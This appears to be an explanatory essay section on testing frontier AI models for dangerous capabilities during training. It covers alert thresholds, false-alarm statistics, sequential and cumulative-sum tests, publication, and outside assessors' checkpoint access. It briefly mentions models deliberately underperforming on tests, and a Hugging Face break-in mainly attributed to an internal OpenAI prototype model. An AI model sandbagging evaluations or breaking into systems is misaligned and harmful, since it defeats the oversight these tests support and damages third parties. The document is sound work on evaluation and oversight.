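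New tools can improve a model's performance without any training compute. A better scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best speed-up on Anthropic's kernel task without any change to the weights. A developer could in principle include such gains in effective compute by converting them into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. But it would need the test results to work out the conversion, so it couldn't use the conversion to decide whether to run the tests.

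A developer can combine several triggers and test at whichever comes first. During pretraining, it can test each time compute doubles. During reinforcement learning, it can do the same but count that stage's compute separately, so that going from 5 units to 10 is a doubling, and also set a maximum number of days between tests. It should also test when it introduces a new scaffold, a much larger reasoning budget or wider access inside the company. Six months is too long as the only limit for a frontier developer, because scores on CyberGym seem to have risen by about 30 points in the five months after February 2026.

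### Working out an alert level

Suppose a developer has a cyber test with 40 equally hard tasks and runs each five times, for 200 attempts per checkpoint. Experts who worked with earlier models have linked a score of 60% to the capability threshold. In past runs, ability never grew by more than 6 points between consecutive tests.

An alert level of 60% would be much too high. A checkpoint whose true success rate is 54% could reach 60% before the next test, so the developer has to catch it now. Its measured score will also vary by chance, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Only about 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true rate, so the alert level that catches this checkpoint 95% of the time is

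$$\text{alert level}=T-g-1.645\,\text{SE}=60-6-5.8\approx 48\%,$$

where $T$ is the score linked to the threshold and $g$ is the most that ability may grow before the next test. In practice, the developer starts deeper testing if the model succeeds in 97 or more of the 200 attempts.

A checkpoint with a true rate of 45% would also reach 97 successes about 18% of the time, although it is still 15 points short of the linked score. The developer can reduce these false alarms by raising the alert level, but it will then miss more checkpoints that need attention:

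| Successes needed for an alert | Catches a checkpoint truly at 54% | False alarm for a checkpoint truly at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 92 of 200 (46%) | 99% | 42% |
| 97 of 200 (48.5%) | 95% | 18% |
| 102 of 200 (51%) | 82% | 5% |
| 108 of 200 (54%) | 53% | 0.6% |

Which row is best depends on how bad each mistake would be. A false alarm might waste two weeks of experts' time. After a miss, the developer keeps training and using a model that may cross the threshold before the next test, with safeguards too weak for it. The next test would almost certainly catch the model, but by then it could already be at 60%.

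Lowering the alert from 102 successes to 97 prevents about 13 misses per hundred checkpoints at 54% and causes about 13 more false alarms per hundred at 45%. If the two kinds of checkpoint are equally common, this is worthwhile whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, which is surely the case for weapons or large cyberattacks. Lowering it further to 92 prevents only 4 more misses per hundred and adds 24 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about six times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true too. But a run probably contains more checkpoints at 45% than at 54%, and a team that gets a false alarm at nearly every other test may stop taking alerts seriously.

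The calculation is fragile in a few places:

- If the model's true rate also drifts by about 2 points between neighbouring checkpoints, the alert level has to fall to about 47%, and false alarms at 45% rise from 18% to 28%.
- If training continues while experts work and ability grows another 3 points in that time, the alert level falls to about 45%. A checkpoint at 45% would then set it off about half the time, which is a good argument for pausing during the expert work.
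- If ability can jump by 12 points between tests, a checkpoint at 48% could reach the linked score before the next one, and the original rule would catch it only about half the time.

The developer should therefore base the growth allowance on the fastest rise in earlier runs rather than the average, and increase it if the new run uses a new training method. The linked score of 60% is an estimate from a few models, and if experts think it could be as low as 55%, the developer should use 55%. Developers should make a similar correction for deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's framework says that if testers can't overcome it, they should use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

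Developers can also reduce false alarms by using more compute. Ten attempts per task instead of five would allow an alert at 200 successes out of 400, which still catches a checkpoint at 54% about 95% of the time and cuts the false-alarm rate at 45% to about 2.5%. The same compute would allow testing twice as often with five attempts. If ability then grows at most 3 points between tests, the alert threshold can rise to 103 successes out of 200, with a false-alarm rate of about 4% per test. Because there are twice as many tests, this option produces about three times as many false alarms as the ten-attempt option, but the developer learns of a problem sooner. Testing more often is probably the better choice when growth is hard to predict.

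### Repeated testing and false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks acceptable for one test can be a problem over a whole run. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten independent tests is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

With five benchmarks on each of the ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92%. The real figures are usually somewhat lower, because errors on related tests tend to coincide. At the alert level of 97 successes, a model that stalled at 45% for ten tests would set off at least one false alarm about 86% of the time.

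The standard statistical remedy is to make each test stricter. With an alert at 108 successes, the chance of a false alarm over ten tests is only about 6%, but the developer would have nearly a 50% chance of missing a checkpoint whose true success rate is 54%. Scientists use stricter cut-offs because they usually most want to avoid false discoveries, but when testing for dangerous capabilities, missing a real one is the worse mistake.

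Smoothing the scores is another option, but it works badly when ability grows quickly. If a model has gone from 42% to 48% to 54%, the average of its last three scores will be about 48%. To catch it 95% of the time from that average, the developer would have to set the alert just under 45%, because averaging reduces the standard error only to about 2 points. A model that had stayed at 45% would set off that alert more than half the time. Smoothing helps when checkpoints are close enough together that ability hardly changes between them, as with a multiple-choice test that takes little compute to run during pretraining.

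A better remedy for agent tests is to confirm an alert before acting on it. Suppose the developer sets the alert at 95 successes, repeats the 200 attempts if a checkpoint reaches it, and calls in the experts only if the second run also reaches 95. This catches a checkpoint with a 54% success rate about 95% of the time, as the single-run rule does, but false alarms at 45% drop from 18% to 7%. Most checkpoints at 45% don't trigger a second run, so the average number of attempts rises by only about a quarter. Repeating the attempts doesn't remove errors that affect both runs, such as leaked answers or a checkpoint that happens to be unusually good.

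Sequential tests let the developer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the developer compares two possible true rates, here 54% and 45%. After each attempt, it calculates how probable all the results so far are under each rate, and it stops when they are 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other. This keeps the chance of choosing the wrong rate at about 5%, whichever rate is true. The test takes about 165 attempts on average, compared with about 330 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. The attempts have to come in random order, because a run that started with the easiest tasks would stop too soon.

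That test concerns one checkpoint. To watch a whole run, a developer can keep a cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control. After each test it adds the score's excess over a reference value and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the new score and $k$ is the reference value, for example 49.5%, halfway between 45% and 54%. If four checkpoints score 46%, 51%, 52% and 53%, the totals are 0, 1.5, 4 and 7.5. With a limit of 6, the fourth test sets off an alert, although no single score reached 54%. The developer can choose the limit by trying the rule on scores from earlier runs. The cumulative sum detects a slow, steady rise well but can react late to a sudden jump, so it should supplement the alert on single scores.

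### The highest of several scores

Some developers, including Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6, base their assessment on the best result from any checkpoint. Suppose five checkpoints each try 40 equally hard tasks once, and each has a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 7.9 points, and the highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean. The reported score would therefore average about 59%, although each checkpoint's true rate is 50%. With ten checkpoints, it would average 62%. With five checkpoints and five attempts per task, it would average about 54%.

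The bias is smaller when the checkpoints' true rates differ. If one checkpoint is 20 points better than the rest, it will nearly always score highest, and its score will be close to its true rate.

A cautious developer still has reason to report the highest score. Ability can shift between domains during training, and a thief might take the most dangerous checkpoint rather than the final one. If even the inflated score is below the alert level, the developer has a stronger case for treating the model as safe on that test. But the highest score is misleading as a measure of progress. If the previous model had one tested checkpoint and the new one has five, the new model could appear 9 points better with no difference in ability.

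To correct the bias, the developer can rerun the test on the highest-scoring checkpoint and report the second score. In the example, that score would average 50%, because the luck that raised the first score doesn't carry over to new attempts. Averaging the two scores would give about 55%, which leaves half of the bias. The retest should use more attempts than the original, since a second score with a standard error of 7.9 points isn't much use on its own.

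Only different tasks can show whether these 40 happened to suit the top-scoring checkpoint. The top two or three are also worth retesting, because the strongest checkpoint may have come second by chance.

### What to publish

Under METR's template, a developer would publish two sets of scores for each capability threshold. "Early warning thresholds" are scores below which the developer is confident that a model hasn't crossed the capability threshold, so they serve the same purpose as alert levels. "Hazardous capability indicators" are the developer's best estimate of how a model that had crossed it would score. In the worked example, these would be roughly 48% and 60%. Outsiders could then check whether the gap between the two is large enough to allow for the growth and noise seen in earlier runs.

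They also need to know how the developer arrived at a reported score:

- which checkpoints it tested, and how far through training each one was
- the number of tasks and attempts
- whether the reported score is the final one, the highest or a retest
- every alert, including false alarms, and what the developer did about it
- any change to the alert level, with the date and the reason

A developer that wants to keep its amount of training secret can give each checkpoint's position as a percentage of the run. Under the template, the developer records changes in a public changelog and justifies them. The date of a change matters because an alert level gives no protection if the developer raises it just after a model reaches it.

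However, the template's two-week deadline for publishing a capability report starts only once the company has approved the report and the model is commercially available. A model that stays inside the company would never meet the second condition. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so its capability report could have stayed private indefinitely. It would be better to require publication for models used internally too, with a delay where the details could help an attacker.

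### Outside access to checkpoints

Outsiders can check published scores only if they can run tests themselves. Until late 2026, they mostly had brief access to a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5 to test cyber, biological and autonomous abilities. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and SecureBio had eight days for two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Those periods are long enough to run several benchmarks but too short to follow a training run.

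The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 go further. thezvi sets out the terms for each assessor:

| Assessor | Access to models and checkpoints | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints | Four months, agreed claims only |
| METR | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, narrower than METR's own proposal |
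| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Transluce | Selected public and unreleased models | About six weeks, no public results on internal-only models |

Apollo's access is described in the most detail. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team can query intermediate checkpoints and see results from reinforcement learning, including rewards and the available reasoning. Access covers only agreed models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

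Critics compared these terms with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors in September: "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had written in October that outside experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

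In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how narrow the access is.

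The assessors are studying alignment and safeguards, but the dispute matters for capability tests too. Checkpoints from part of one run can't show whether an ability began to rise earlier, or whether it is growing faster than in the previous model. To check a developer's alert rule, an outside team would need to choose its own checkpoints from the whole run and from the previous model. It would also need helpful-only versions and enough computing power to repeat the agent tasks.
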